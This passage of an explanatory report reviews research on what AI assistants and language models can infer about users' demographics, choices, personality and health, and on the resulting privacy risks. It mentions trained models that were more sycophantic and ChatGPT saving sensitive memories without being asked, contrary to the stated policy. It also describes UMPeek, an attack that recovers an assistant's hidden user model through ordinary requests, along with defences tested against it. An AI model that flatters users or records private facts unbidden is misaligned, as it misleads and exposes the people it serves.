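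It is less clear whether the names of places and organisations were removed. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that software removed them, but their methods section describes that software as a tool for auditing disclosures. If a name such as "Lagos" stayed in the text, the country would often have been easy to guess. Even without such names, messages in Portuguese would reveal the country of most Brazilians.

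The researchers scored the guesses by F1, which combines two percentages. Of the people Llama labelled as women, 76% were women, and it correctly labelled 50% of the women in the study. F1 for women is therefore 2 × 0.76 × 0.50 / (0.76 + 0.50), or about 0.6. The table averages F1 over all groups and gives larger groups more weight.

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Simple model trained on words, style and topics | Llama 3.3 |
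|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama got the country right for 81% of people, the gender for 76% and the age bracket for 52%. Someone who answered "India", "man" and "25 to 34" every time would have been right for 43%, 66% and 40%. The gain is large for country but modest for gender and age. On age, Llama hardly beat the simple model, though that model had the advantage of training on other participants. Llama guessed gender with 73% accuracy from only the first 5% of a person's history.

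The errors followed a pattern. Llama gave a short reason for each guess, and Zaman and Garimella found four stereotypes in a sample of 600 reasons. Llama read technical topics as male, technical skill as Western, fluent English as American and contemporary interests as young. The reasons a model gives may not be what actually produced its answer, but the mistakes point the same way:

- It took 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women.
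- It identified the country of 95% of the Indian users, 75% of the Nigerians and 53% of the Pakistanis. In 113 of the 200 cases where it failed to name the right country, it answered the United States or the United Kingdom.
- It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right bracket. Some of its reasons cited their use of modern software as a sign of youth.

These errors also cast doubt on some of the correct answers. If Llama correctly labels a user who asks about Linux as a man, it might well have given the same label to a woman who asked the same question. It would then be relying on the starting odds for people who ask about Linux, as the models did in the tests of stereotyped preferences, and would have inferred little about this particular user.

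### The same people's chats, searches and viewing

Of the Indian participants, 212 also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. Llama predicted six attributes from each record separately. The table shows weighted F1, with the best result for each attribute in bold.

| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
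| Age bracket | **0.54** | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Education | **0.78** | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Voting preference | **0.52** | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Gender | 0.88 | **0.90** | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | **0.62** | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | **0.83** | 0.72 |

Chats were best for inferring age, education and voting preference, and searches were best for gender, religion and income. Viewing histories were worst for everything except religion, where they were slightly better than chats.

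The differences in how well Llama inferred gender mean very little. The group had 174 men and 38 women, so always guessing "man" would score about 0.74. Llama found about 23 of the women from their Google searches and about 20 from their chats. The differences for age are larger. Llama put about 117 people in the right age bracket from their chats, 95 from their Google searches and 86 from their viewing histories. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over from any of these records.

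Some of the differences fit how people use each service. People search YouTube for particular prayers and rituals, which often reveals their religion at once. With an AI assistant, they may spend months discussing a degree course or a problem at work. Income is hard to infer from searches because wealthy people look up ordinary things and students look up luxuries they can't afford. Viewing histories also include videos that played automatically, and perhaps those watched by others in the household.

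But the study compares what Llama could infer from each of the four records, and doesn't test YouTube's recommender. A recommender can also compare each person with millions of others. The model in the study of Facebook likes was trained on data from people whose answers the researchers knew, while Llama relied on general knowledge. A model trained this way on viewing histories might do much better than 0.29 on voting, and one trained this way on chats might also do better than Llama did.

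The results show that chats contain more information about users than they deliberately share, but don't show that chats reveal more than all the data a platform has. An assistant's advantage seems to depend on which fact it is trying to infer.

### Predicting the next action

Knowing someone's age bracket helps little in predicting whether they will like the next video. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this kind of prediction with a benchmark called OmniBehavior, which contains 2.12 million interactions by 200 users of Kuaishou, the Chinese video platform, from September to November 2025. The interactions cover videos, live streams, advertisements, shopping (including customer service conversations) and searches.

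The researchers had a language model list the interests each person showed in each setting, and each additional setting lengthened the list by about 20% to 30%. They also traced 180 purchases and similar events back through the logs. In 82% of cases, the activity leading up to the event took place in more than one setting, and more than 60% of the decisions relied on clues from over three days earlier. One user searched for the brand Xiaomi, came across it in several parts of the app and bought something during a live stream 12 days later.

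This supports the idea that evidence from many parts of a person's life reveals more about them, though a longer list of interests doesn't necessarily improve predictions. We also can't tell from the logs whether the search caused the purchase. All five settings belong to a single platform, Kuaishou, which can combine a person's searches, purchases and viewing without an assistant. A fair comparison therefore can't assume that platforms have only clicks on videos to work with.

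The models then had to predict what users did next in 6,000 cases, such as whether someone liked a video, how long they watched it or what they wrote to customer service. The models received a profile of the user, part of the user's history and a description of the current situation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100 overall, and GPT-5.2 scored 39.07. Three people with master's degrees in engineering averaged 56.11 on a sample of the same tasks, using a searchable display of the same information. They didn't know the users, so their score isn't an upper limit.

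The models did learn something from the individual's history. Given one case in which a user took an action and one in which the user didn't, Qwen3-235B ranked them correctly 67% of the time with the user's own history, 52% with no history and 49% with someone else's. But giving models up to four times the usual amount of history didn't consistently help.

The models also simulated users as too active, too polite and too alike. Real users took positive actions such as likes less than 10% of the time, and the models overestimated this activity by 40% to 60%. Real customers were often angry with customer service, while simulated ones stayed neutral or pleasant. The differences between real users were more than three times as large as the differences in each user's own behaviour at different times. For simulated users, the two were nearly equal. A user model with these biases would have trouble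 detecting that someone is about to leave a service or has a taste that few others share.

The models tested in *OmniBehavior* date from 2025 and are well behind today's best. Newer work suggests that training matters a great deal. In *OmniSimulator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), much the same team trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 9,881 worked examples from 200 other Kuaishou users. Each example showed the reasoning from a person's background and recent behaviour to a prediction. They reported that this training raised the model's score by 34% and made it competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 40.49 in the original test. Letting Qwen3 models without this training reason at length before answering made almost no difference, because they mostly produced generic justifications.

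The same effect is stronger in shopping. In *ShopMind*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of predicting a shopper's exact next action on OPeRA, a dataset of online shopping sessions. A language model not trained on shopping records was right 6.1% of the time, and training on them raised this to 29.4%. Their own system, ShopMind, reached 41.2%. It keeps written notes on what the shopper believes, is unsure about and intends to do. It then predicts where each of four possible actions would lead, and uses a model trained on real shopping sessions to help choose among them.

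ShopMind's accuracy on records from the shopping site Taobao fell from 53.6% to 13.3% when the researchers removed its notes guessing why shoppers acted as they did. This is evidence that guesses about people's reasons can help predict their behaviour, and an assistant could use such guesses too. But the shoppers never confirmed them, so the notes may improve predictions without describing what anyone was thinking.

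In both cases, a general-purpose language model improved greatly when it learned from the kind of records that platforms constantly collect. An assistant that has only conversations and general knowledge would start closer to the 6.1%.

### When people say what they will do

An assistant should still have one large advantage because people tell it their plans. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps, using a game in which people have some reason to mislead. Forty-two students at a Chinese university each played six rounds with each of five AI agents. In every round, the student and the agent could talk before deciding whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, they got 2 points each. If only one did, the other player got 3 and the cooperator got nothing. If neither did, both got nothing.

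Eight language models then predicted whether the students would cooperate. Given one round in which a student cooperated and one in which a student didn't, the models correctly rated cooperation as more likely in the first 80% of the time when they used the record of past decisions, 70% when they used only the dialogue, and 79% when they used both. The dialogue was informative on its own, but adding it to the record didn't detectably improve the predictions.

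The models relied too heavily on students' promises. In rounds where students announced a decision, giving the models that round's dialogue raised accuracy only from 73% to 74%, but this average combines two large effects that nearly cancel out.

| Rounds in which students | Accuracy from past decisions | After adding the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their word (470) | 76% | 95% |
| Broke their word (176) | 65% | 17% |

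The clearest cases were the 53 rounds in which students announced a decision they hadn't made before in that game. Including the dialogue raised the models' estimate of the chance that students would keep their word from 13% to 69%. The students actually did so 40% of the time, so the statements were useful evidence, but the models gave them far too much weight. Adding a record of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds lowered the estimate to 40%, the observed rate.

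The students' behaviour also depended on whom they faced. They cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with an agent designed to be agreeable and 54.5% with an extraverted one, but the models predicted almost no difference (64.5% and 63.1%). An assistant that learns how people treat it may therefore not be able to predict how they treat others.

This was a small study of students playing for low stakes, and the researchers had switched off the models' ability to reason before answering. Someone who asks an assistant for a running plan also has much less reason to bluff. But they may sincerely say they will run three times a week and then run only once. If the assistant gets no information about the actual runs, it will continue to treat the plan as a habit. A fitness app that records only the runs would predict the person's running better, though it would have no record that they had hoped to do more.

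### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given one person's data and asked to answer or choose as that person would. Studies of twins come closest to testing whether a system can predict choices it has never seen the person make. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises the best-known examples. In one, Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave a language model each person's transcript, averaging about 6,500 words. The model answered questions from the General Social Survey, a large American questionnaire, as if it were that person.

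People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues had the participants answer again two weeks later and measured how consistent they were. They then divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's consistency

A score of 1 means that a twin matches a person's answers as well as the person matches their own answers two weeks later. On the General Social Survey, twins built from interviews scored 0.83, and twins built only from demographic facts scored 0.74. The interviews closed about a third of the gap between demographics and a perfect score. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised the score to 0.86. The interview twins scored lower, at 0.66, on economic games, where people made decisions instead of describing themselves.

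Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans, produced similar figures. Twins built from it had an accuracy of about 0.72. The participants' own consistency was about 0.82, so the normalised accuracy was 0.72/0.82, or 0.88.

Normalising is fair, since no twin should have to predict random changes of mind, but it can make a weak result look strong. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used Twin-2K-500 to predict yes-or-no purchase decisions, such as whether someone would buy a 30-pack of Capri Sun for $9.43. It tested a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, on 30 people and 20 products the model hadn't encountered before. With each person's full survey transcript, the model was right 57.3% of the time. Participants gave the same answer in two waves of the survey 85% of the time, so the normalised accuracy is 67%. A coin toss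 would be right 50% of the time, which normalises to 59%.

Deng and colleagues used a language model to identify which earlier answers mattered for purchases. It selected seven questions about restraint in spending and avoiding popular brands, along with rules for when each applied. With only this evidence, accuracy rose to 62.3%, and larger models that read the full transcript were not detectably more accurate. A long record of a person's life may therefore be of little use until the system can identify which parts are relevant to the decision.

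### Why a good average can hide the individual

Many studies of twins give partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by 1 out of a possible 6 and scores 0.83. If five people answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, a twin that answers 4 for all of them has an average error of 1.2. Its accuracy is then 1 − 1.2/6 = 0.80, even though its answers don't distinguish between any of the five people.

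Something close to this happened when Peng and colleagues tested twins from Twin-2K-500 on 164 outcomes, as Kinzinger and Hartmann recount.

| What the twin knew | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full record of the person's answers | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| Random answers | 0.629 |

Knowing hundreds of a person's answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over knowing nothing about them. A better test of individual knowledge is whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also did. That correlation was only 0.197, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Like Kuaishou's simulated users, the twins also varied less than real people, in this case on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

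Results from 2026 are mixed. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and tested the twins on 183 questions they had held back. The best versions reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59, far above Peng and colleagues' figure. The panel asks many questions about work, family and household finances, and the answers may be easier to infer from one another than reactions to a psychology experiment. Twins did better with people's original answers than with a written summary of them, which is relevant to assistants because their memories often consist of summaries.

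Results from a Dutch survey are less encouraging. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict people's answers from 2023 using the same people's answers from earlier years. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers exactly with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts such as age and income, and 53.1% when it could also look up relevant past answers. Personal data helped the models much more with reproducing the distribution of answers across the population than with predicting individual answers. The models did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst on people with unusual patterns of answers. The researchers also sorted people into types, first by their real answers and then by the models' predicted answers, and the two sets of types were mostly unrelated.

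Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found the same weakness when older models filled in a personality questionnaire after reading a person's Facebook posts. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions. The models did better for people near the middle of each trait and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes. By contrast, the predictions of the earlier model trained on Facebook likes had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own answers. The two studies measured success differently, but it looks as though training can matter more than having text that a language model can read.

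Researchers usually build twins from interviews or surveys designed to cover a person's life. A user's chats with an assistant may run to far more than 6,500 words, but most could be about practical tasks such as making spreadsheets. These studies therefore don't show how good a twin built from an ordinary ChatGPT user's chats would be.

### Testing personalisation on the people themselves

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using information about individuals produces responses they prefer. In the study, 530 returning PRISM participants compared four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and another was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers trained the other two on everyone's PRISM ratings, and one of these also learned an embedding for each participant.

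When participants saw a first answer from each model, they preferred the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everyone 28.5%, the ordinary model 22.0%, and the one with the description 17.7%. Most of the improvement over the ordinary model therefore came from learning what people in general liked. After longer conversations, participants rated the individually trained model 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale than the one trained on everyone, and were willing to pay about ten cents a week more for it.

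The poor result for descriptions in the prompt is surprising, because commercial assistants usually personalise this way. But the model that used them also gave the shortest answers, which explains much of the poor result. The models were small by today's standards, and each participant supplied only a few conversations. The small benefit of individual training probably isn't due to changes in participants' tastes, since 92% of them agreed that what they wrote in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

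The trained models were also slightly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Participants rated sycophantic answers higher, so a model can win such a comparison partly by pleasing people.

The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using their background, their values and their description of what they wanted from an AI. As a group, the simulated participants ranked the four models almost exactly as the real ones did, but they were much less accurate for individuals. GPT-4o picked a person's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held its own conversations in their place. Guessing would give 25%, and the participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings 68.8% of the time. A company could use such simulations to choose the best model for its customers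 in general, but they would not reliably predict what any one customer prefers.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether assistants infer more than platforms do, researchers would have to test both on the same people. Some studies compare language models with specialised recommenders. *Why Thinking Hurts* (2026), for example, uses the histories of 38,781 people on a video service, along with data on advertisements and products. But these datasets contain past interactions with items and no conversations, so researchers can use them to test which kind of model makes better use of a platform's records, not whether chats would reveal more.

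Zaman and Garimella have shown that people will donate both kinds of history if researchers ask and pay them. The missing part is a platform willing to run its own recommender on the volunteers' accounts and hand over the predictions. For each person, the researchers could then compare

- the platform's recommender, using the platform's records
- a language model using the same records
- the same language model using only the person's chats
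- the language model using both
- a simple baseline that knows only age, gender and country.

The researchers could measure the effect of the model by testing the recommender and the language model on the same records, and the effect of the data by giving one language model different records. For a fair comparison, they should also test a version of the assistant trained on other volunteers' chats and later choices.

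All the systems would have to base their predictions on data from before a fixed date. The researchers could check predicted facts against a questionnaire, and train a small model to read the same facts from the recommender's embeddings. To test predictions of actions, they should show people some videos at random, so that the test includes videos the recommender would have left out. They should also test predictions of actions elsewhere, such as purchases from a shop that neither system can observe.

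Participants could choose between things they had never bought, such as a cookery class and a bicycle service, and actually receive one of the things they chose. They could repeat some of the choices two weeks later, which would show how consistent they are. A month after that, the researchers could ask whether they were glad of what they chose. A system might correctly predict that someone will buy something but fail to predict that they will regret it. An assistant that has heard the person's reasons could plausibly predict the regret better.

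The study wouldn't have to be very large. With 30 people and 20 products, Deng and colleagues measured an improvement of 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Ten times as many people would reduce the margin to about 1.1 points. But the volunteers would have to include people who rarely use an assistant as well as people who use one all day, or the result would apply only to enthusiasts.

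An assistant is unlikely to beat YouTube at predicting what people watch on YouTube. It has a better chance of beating YouTube at predicting choices people make elsewhere, especially if they have discussed similar decisions with it. How well chats and platform records together predict choices may matter most in practice, because Gemini can already use both with a user's permission.

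## What private facts does such a model expose, and to whom?

Suppose the woman with the faulty bicycle tells an assistant that she is pregnant and asks whether she can keep cycling. She later regrets mentioning it and deletes the conversation. But the assistant still has two other conversations, in which she asked which cheeses are safe to eat and how much folic acid to take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users are pregnant, so the odds are 1 to 49, and that pregnant users are 10 times as likely as other users to ask about the cheeses and 15 times as likely to ask about folic acid. If the two questions are independent evidence, the odds that she is pregnant become 150 to 49, a probability of about 75%.

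She deleted what she had disclosed but left her questions about cheese, which implied it. Most people know roughly what they have told an assistant. It is much harder for them to know what someone could infer from it, because that depends on what the reader knows about other people who ask similar questions.

### What ordinary text gives away

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad demonstration that language models can infer private facts about people from what they write. In one example, someone complained about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often have to turn that way.

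The researchers read 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and noted any of eight facts they could work out about each writer. Nine language models then guessed the same facts. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%) and worst on income (62.5%). The researchers chose forums likely to contain personal details and scored only the facts they were fairly sure of, so these figures apply to people who leave enough clues for a careful human reader. Reading the comments took the researchers about 112 hours, and they estimate that the models were 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. At a hundredth of the price, some people might pay to have the comments of thousands of strangers analysed, though few would pay a human reader to do it.

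The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanked out places, ages, organisations, dates and numbers. GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy, down from 86%, even though the tool was supposed to have removed every place name. The table covers the five attributes that the tool could redact.

| How hard the researchers found the inference | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on redacted text |
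|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Redaction helped most where people had more or less stated the fact. It helped less when a reader had to reason from hints. Level 4 was an exception, and the hint there was often a name the reader could look up, such as that of a local drink. The hardest group is so small that a single guess could account for its drop in accuracy.

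An assistant can also steer a conversation to draw out personal facts it doesn't have. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), 566 people exchanged 15 messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4, which then estimated their personalities. When the chatbot was instructed to assess personality without revealing that it was doing so, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's questionnaire answers. The correlation was 0.22 when it was only trying to get to know them, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary helpful assistant. People found the covert assessment about as pleasant as the friendly chat. The model trained on Facebook likes reached 0.56, so a short conversation about everyday tasks reveals rather little about personality unless the assistant tries to draw it out.

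Months of conversations may reveal more. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) studied real ChatGPT histories in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the histories came from 668 people and that accuracy reached 60% for traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability. If the task was to sort people into two equal groups, guessing would give 50%, so 60% would be a modest result. It would be much better if there were three groups. Since 60% is also the highest figure, these results are less worrying than Staab and colleagues' results on location.

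### What ChatGPT wrote down

An assistant with a memory also writes down some of its inferences. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories about 65 of them.

To find out whether the user had asked for each memory, the researchers searched their preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, so ChatGPT apparently saved the other 96% of memories unprompted. The true share of unprompted memories is probably a little lower, because the search would miss requests such as "from now on, answer in Italian".

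GPT-4o then labelled what the memories contained.

| Content | Share of memories | Share of people with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Especially sensitive data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological content | 52% | 97% |

Two of the researchers checked these labels on 100 memories. On personal and sensitive data, they agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% on average. On psychological content, the figures were 96% and 93%, so the 52% for psychological content is more reliable than the 28% for personal data. The 28% is also oddly low, given that European law defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which would seem to cover nearly every memory in someone's account. GPT-4o must have applied the definition more narrowly.

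Most of this "psychological content" is less alarming than it sounds. Nearly three quarters of these memories recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and an assistant that remembered no preferences would be of little use. But one memory recorded that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. A video platform might be able to guess such feelings from viewing habits, but it would have no reason to write them in a sentence anyone could read.

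Dash and colleagues conclude that the memories were mostly faithful, because 84% were grounded in what users had said. This figure is the average share of a memory's words that also occurred somewhere in the user's conversation or in earlier memories. The share fell to 47% when the researchers looked only at the message that triggered the memory. A memory can also reuse a user's words but change their meaning. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana, which is likely but not what the user wrote.

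GPT-4o's judgement of whether each memory followed from the evidence is more informative. GPT-4o rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access. But earlier memories counted as evidence, so an early mistake could look well supported when it was repeated later.

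OpenAI said in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so saving 96% of the memories without a detected request did not break its stated policy. But OpenAI also said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. About 144 of the 2,050 memories (7%) were labelled sensitive, and only 84 memories of any kind followed a detected request. If GPT-4o's labels are roughly right, ChatGPT saved at least 60 sensitive memories without a recognisable request.

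Zaman and Hoque (2026) report in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* that by September 2026 OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's list of memories with a summary, although users could switch back. As far as they could tell, users' exported data no longer includes individual memories. The new system may well make fewer mistakes, but outsiders can't audit it the way Dash and colleagues audited the old one.

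### Health

Zaman and Hoque used Llama to search for health information in the donated ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella had used, and found it in 21% of 179,057 conversations. Much of this information was not very sensitive. In about 40% of the conversations with health information, the main disclosure was an age, sex or occupation given as context for a health question, and in another quarter it was diet, exercise or sleep. Symptoms accounted for 16%, named hospitals or doctors for 9%, and stigmatised conditions such as mental illness or sexually transmitted infections for 8%.

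Llama's instructions were to treat any symptom, drug or test result as the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. Some of the 21% will therefore concern someone else, such as a parent or child. Two researchers agreed with 94% of Llama's labels in a sample of 200, but they checked the labels against the same rules.

The researchers also examined 7,051 memories, 95% of which ChatGPT had saved without a detected request. It is unclear how many contained health information, because the results conflict. Llama put 41% of the memories in a health category but gave 82% the lowest risk score, which the instructions reserved for text with no personal health data.

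Zaman and Hoque argue that memory increases the danger by turning passing symptoms into permanent traits, but their counts don't show this. High-risk items made up 3.6% of both conversations and memories, and the share of health disclosures that were mainly about symptoms fell from 16% in conversations to 4% in memories. Their examples are more persuasive. One memory, with the details altered to protect the user, described a 52-year-old who runs a family farm and attends a local rehabilitation programme for severe depression. A neighbour could probably identify someone from that description. The same facts might also have been in the chats, but scattered over months, so a reader would have had to search for them.

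### Who could obtain the model

The company that runs the assistant has the fullest access. It holds the chats and the memories, and can later run a better model over old conversations to infer things today's model misses. Employees or contractors may also read some chats to check quality.

A court can order a company to hand over records it still holds. Lawyers could then use a language model to search years of chats for signs of drinking or an affair, even in conversations where the user mentioned neither.

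Thieves could do the same with stolen logs. Staab and colleagues mention a 2019 leak of hundreds of millions of Chinese chat logs. Someone who breaks into a single account may not need the logs, because they can ask the assistant what it knows about the account's owner. Zaman and Hoque also warn about shared family devices. A partner or parent who picks up an unlocked tablet needs no technical skill to learn private facts, and may be the person the user most wants to hide them from.

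Advertisers could learn about users without seeing their chats. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on the context of conversations. If an AI company showed an advertisement for maternity clothes only to users it believed were pregnant, the advertiser could infer a pregnancy from each click.

People who deal with a user's assistant may also learn private facts about the user. Suppose a colleague asks the assistant to suggest a restaurant for a joint dinner, without mentioning diet. If it suggests only vegetarian ones, the colleague can guess that the user is vegetarian. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider could learn from such choices by making only ordinary requests, with no access to the account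 or its memory. They scored the outsider's conclusions from 0, for getting nothing right, to 1, for recovering everything relevant in the user model without errors. Their attack, UMPeek, scored 0.619, and the best of seven earlier methods scored 0.100.

Several of the earlier methods were built to extract stored text or hidden instructions, which partly explains the gap. In a smaller test on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, UMPeek scored 0.500 with at most three requests, and the best rival method scored 0.180. The histories were synthetic. Li and colleagues also tried to recover only facts they knew each service had kept, so a real outsider would have a harder time. Still, companies can't assume a user model is private just because outsiders can't inspect it directly.

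### What users object to

Most people in the study by Monteiro and colleagues didn't mind that an AI could infer things about them. The researchers adapted Shaikh and colleagues' General User Models to read exported ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users each rated about 12 of the inferences about themselves. Participants picked half of these, and the other half were those the software ranked as most sensitive. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Participants reported far more interest than distress, and one compared the experience to reading a journal.

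Even so, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Intrusive inferences bothered people more when they were also surprising, with average comfort at 1.74, compared with 3.17 when they were expected. People also felt that some inferences were accurate but inappropriate for the system to make. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

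Participants cared even more about who would use an inference. Their average comfort was 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the user's behalf. Participants had chosen to deal with the AI company and felt they got something in return. They were few, mostly young and familiar with AI, and had volunteered to let software go through their chats, so people in general may well be less comfortable.

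In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) used a larger survey to estimate the dollar value of some of these worries. The survey asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical plans that differed in price and data handling. Zou, who works at the company Profound, then fitted a logit model like the one for coffee and tea. A feature's dollar value is its effect on a plan's utility divided by the utility lost when the price rises by one dollar. For instance, if human review lowers utility by 0.56 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.05, avoiding human review is worth 0.56/0.05, or $11.20 a month.

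Those two effects are invented, but $11.20 was Zou's actual estimate. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97. Nobody had to pay, so these amounts are stated preferences and are probably too high. The ranking is more believable than the amounts, and it fits what Monteiro and colleagues found. People seem less bothered by a machine processing their conversations than by other people reading them or advertisers profiting from them. Neither study shows how much people would pay to prevent inference itself, because Zou didn't offer a plan without it.

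Zou also found that nearly everyone was concerned about privacy, but knowing the platform's policy on training predicted whether people did anything about it, while their concern didn't. People who do nothing may still care, since many may not know there is a setting to change.

### When the inference is wrong

Wrong guesses can harm people too. If 75% of the people who ask about safe cheeses and folic acid are pregnant, a model that infers pregnancy from those questions will be wrong about the other 25%. Some of them will be cooking for a friend. Others will be trying to conceive or will have recently miscarried, and advertisements for prams could hurt them far more than an accurate guess would have hurt someone else. An employer or insurer who obtained a false record of depression might treat the person as badly as if it were true.

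Zaman and Garimella make a similar point about their demographic guesses, which expose people who fit a model's assumptions and misdescribe those who don't. Monteiro and colleagues' ratings suggest that being misdescribed is often more unpleasant than being exposed. Participants were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate (9%), and with 22 of the about 34 they considered inaccurate (roughly two thirds).

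The software mistook a detail in a job description that one participant had pasted in for a fact about that participant, and mistook another participant's single request for a habit. One participant wanted to be able to reply, "chat, you're wrong", but users can only correct inferences they can see, and correcting them may mean disclosing more. For example, a user who explains that their questions about antidepressants were for a brother also gives the company information about the brother.

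Removing data can make wrong inferences more common. After redaction, GPT-4's first guess about where Reddit users lived was wrong 45% of the time, up from 14%. This protects users from someone who needs the right answer, but not from a company that acts on a wrong guess.

### How well the defences work

Users can keep some personal details out of a question by rewording it. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield that warns users what an assistant might remember from a question and suggests a more general version. It would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. The researchers tested two versions on about 36 questions. They judged that every rewording from one version revealed less about the user and that 87% were as useful as the original question. For the other version, the figures were 96% and 91%.

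These are good results for a very small test, but it measured only whether the new wording attributed less to the user. A reader might still infer the fact, because someone who asks for strategies for quitting cannabis is much more likely than average to smoke it. A tougher test would reword a person's entire history and count how many facts a language model could still recover, as Staab and colleagues did with redaction. Rewording also can't help people who want to know what their own blood test means, because the answer depends on the result.

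Zaman and Hoque recommend processing more on the user's own device. A small model could mask sensitive details before a message leaves the phone, or answer health questions without sending them anywhere. They tested neither idea. Masking would probably have the limits that Staab and colleagues found, since it removes names and numbers but leaves other hints about the user. Answering on the device should work much better, because the company would never receive the question and so couldn't analyse it, lose it or hand it to a court. But the user would have to accept a weaker model, and a relative with access to the phone could still read the conversations.

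Deletion has a narrower effect than users might expect. If an assistant builds its memory from past chats, deleting a memory but not the chat behind it may only remove the memory until the next update. Deleting the chat as well still leaves other chats that imply the same fact, and it doesn't erase copies that a thief or a court already has. Zaman and Garimella's test comes closest to measuring this. After the researchers removed messages that stated a gender, Llama still guessed users' gender modestly better than it would have by always answering "man". Deleting everything on a subject, including innocent-looking questions, should protect users better.

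None of this stops an assistant from revealing private facts about its user through the choices it makes. Li and colleagues tested three defences. Two screened each response before the assistant sent it, but after 16 follow-up requests the attack still recovered about 65% and 90%, respectively, as much as it did with no defence. The third compared each choice with the one the assistant would have made without its user model, and withheld choices that revealed too much. It cut recovery to about 38% of the undefended level, but no setting both stopped the leak and kept the assistant as useful as before. The colleague planning dinner learns about the user's diet because the assistant picks restaurants where the user can eat. To hide the diet completely, the assistant would sometimes have to suggest restaurants where the user can't.

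## Does knowing a person's preferences make AI more persuasive?

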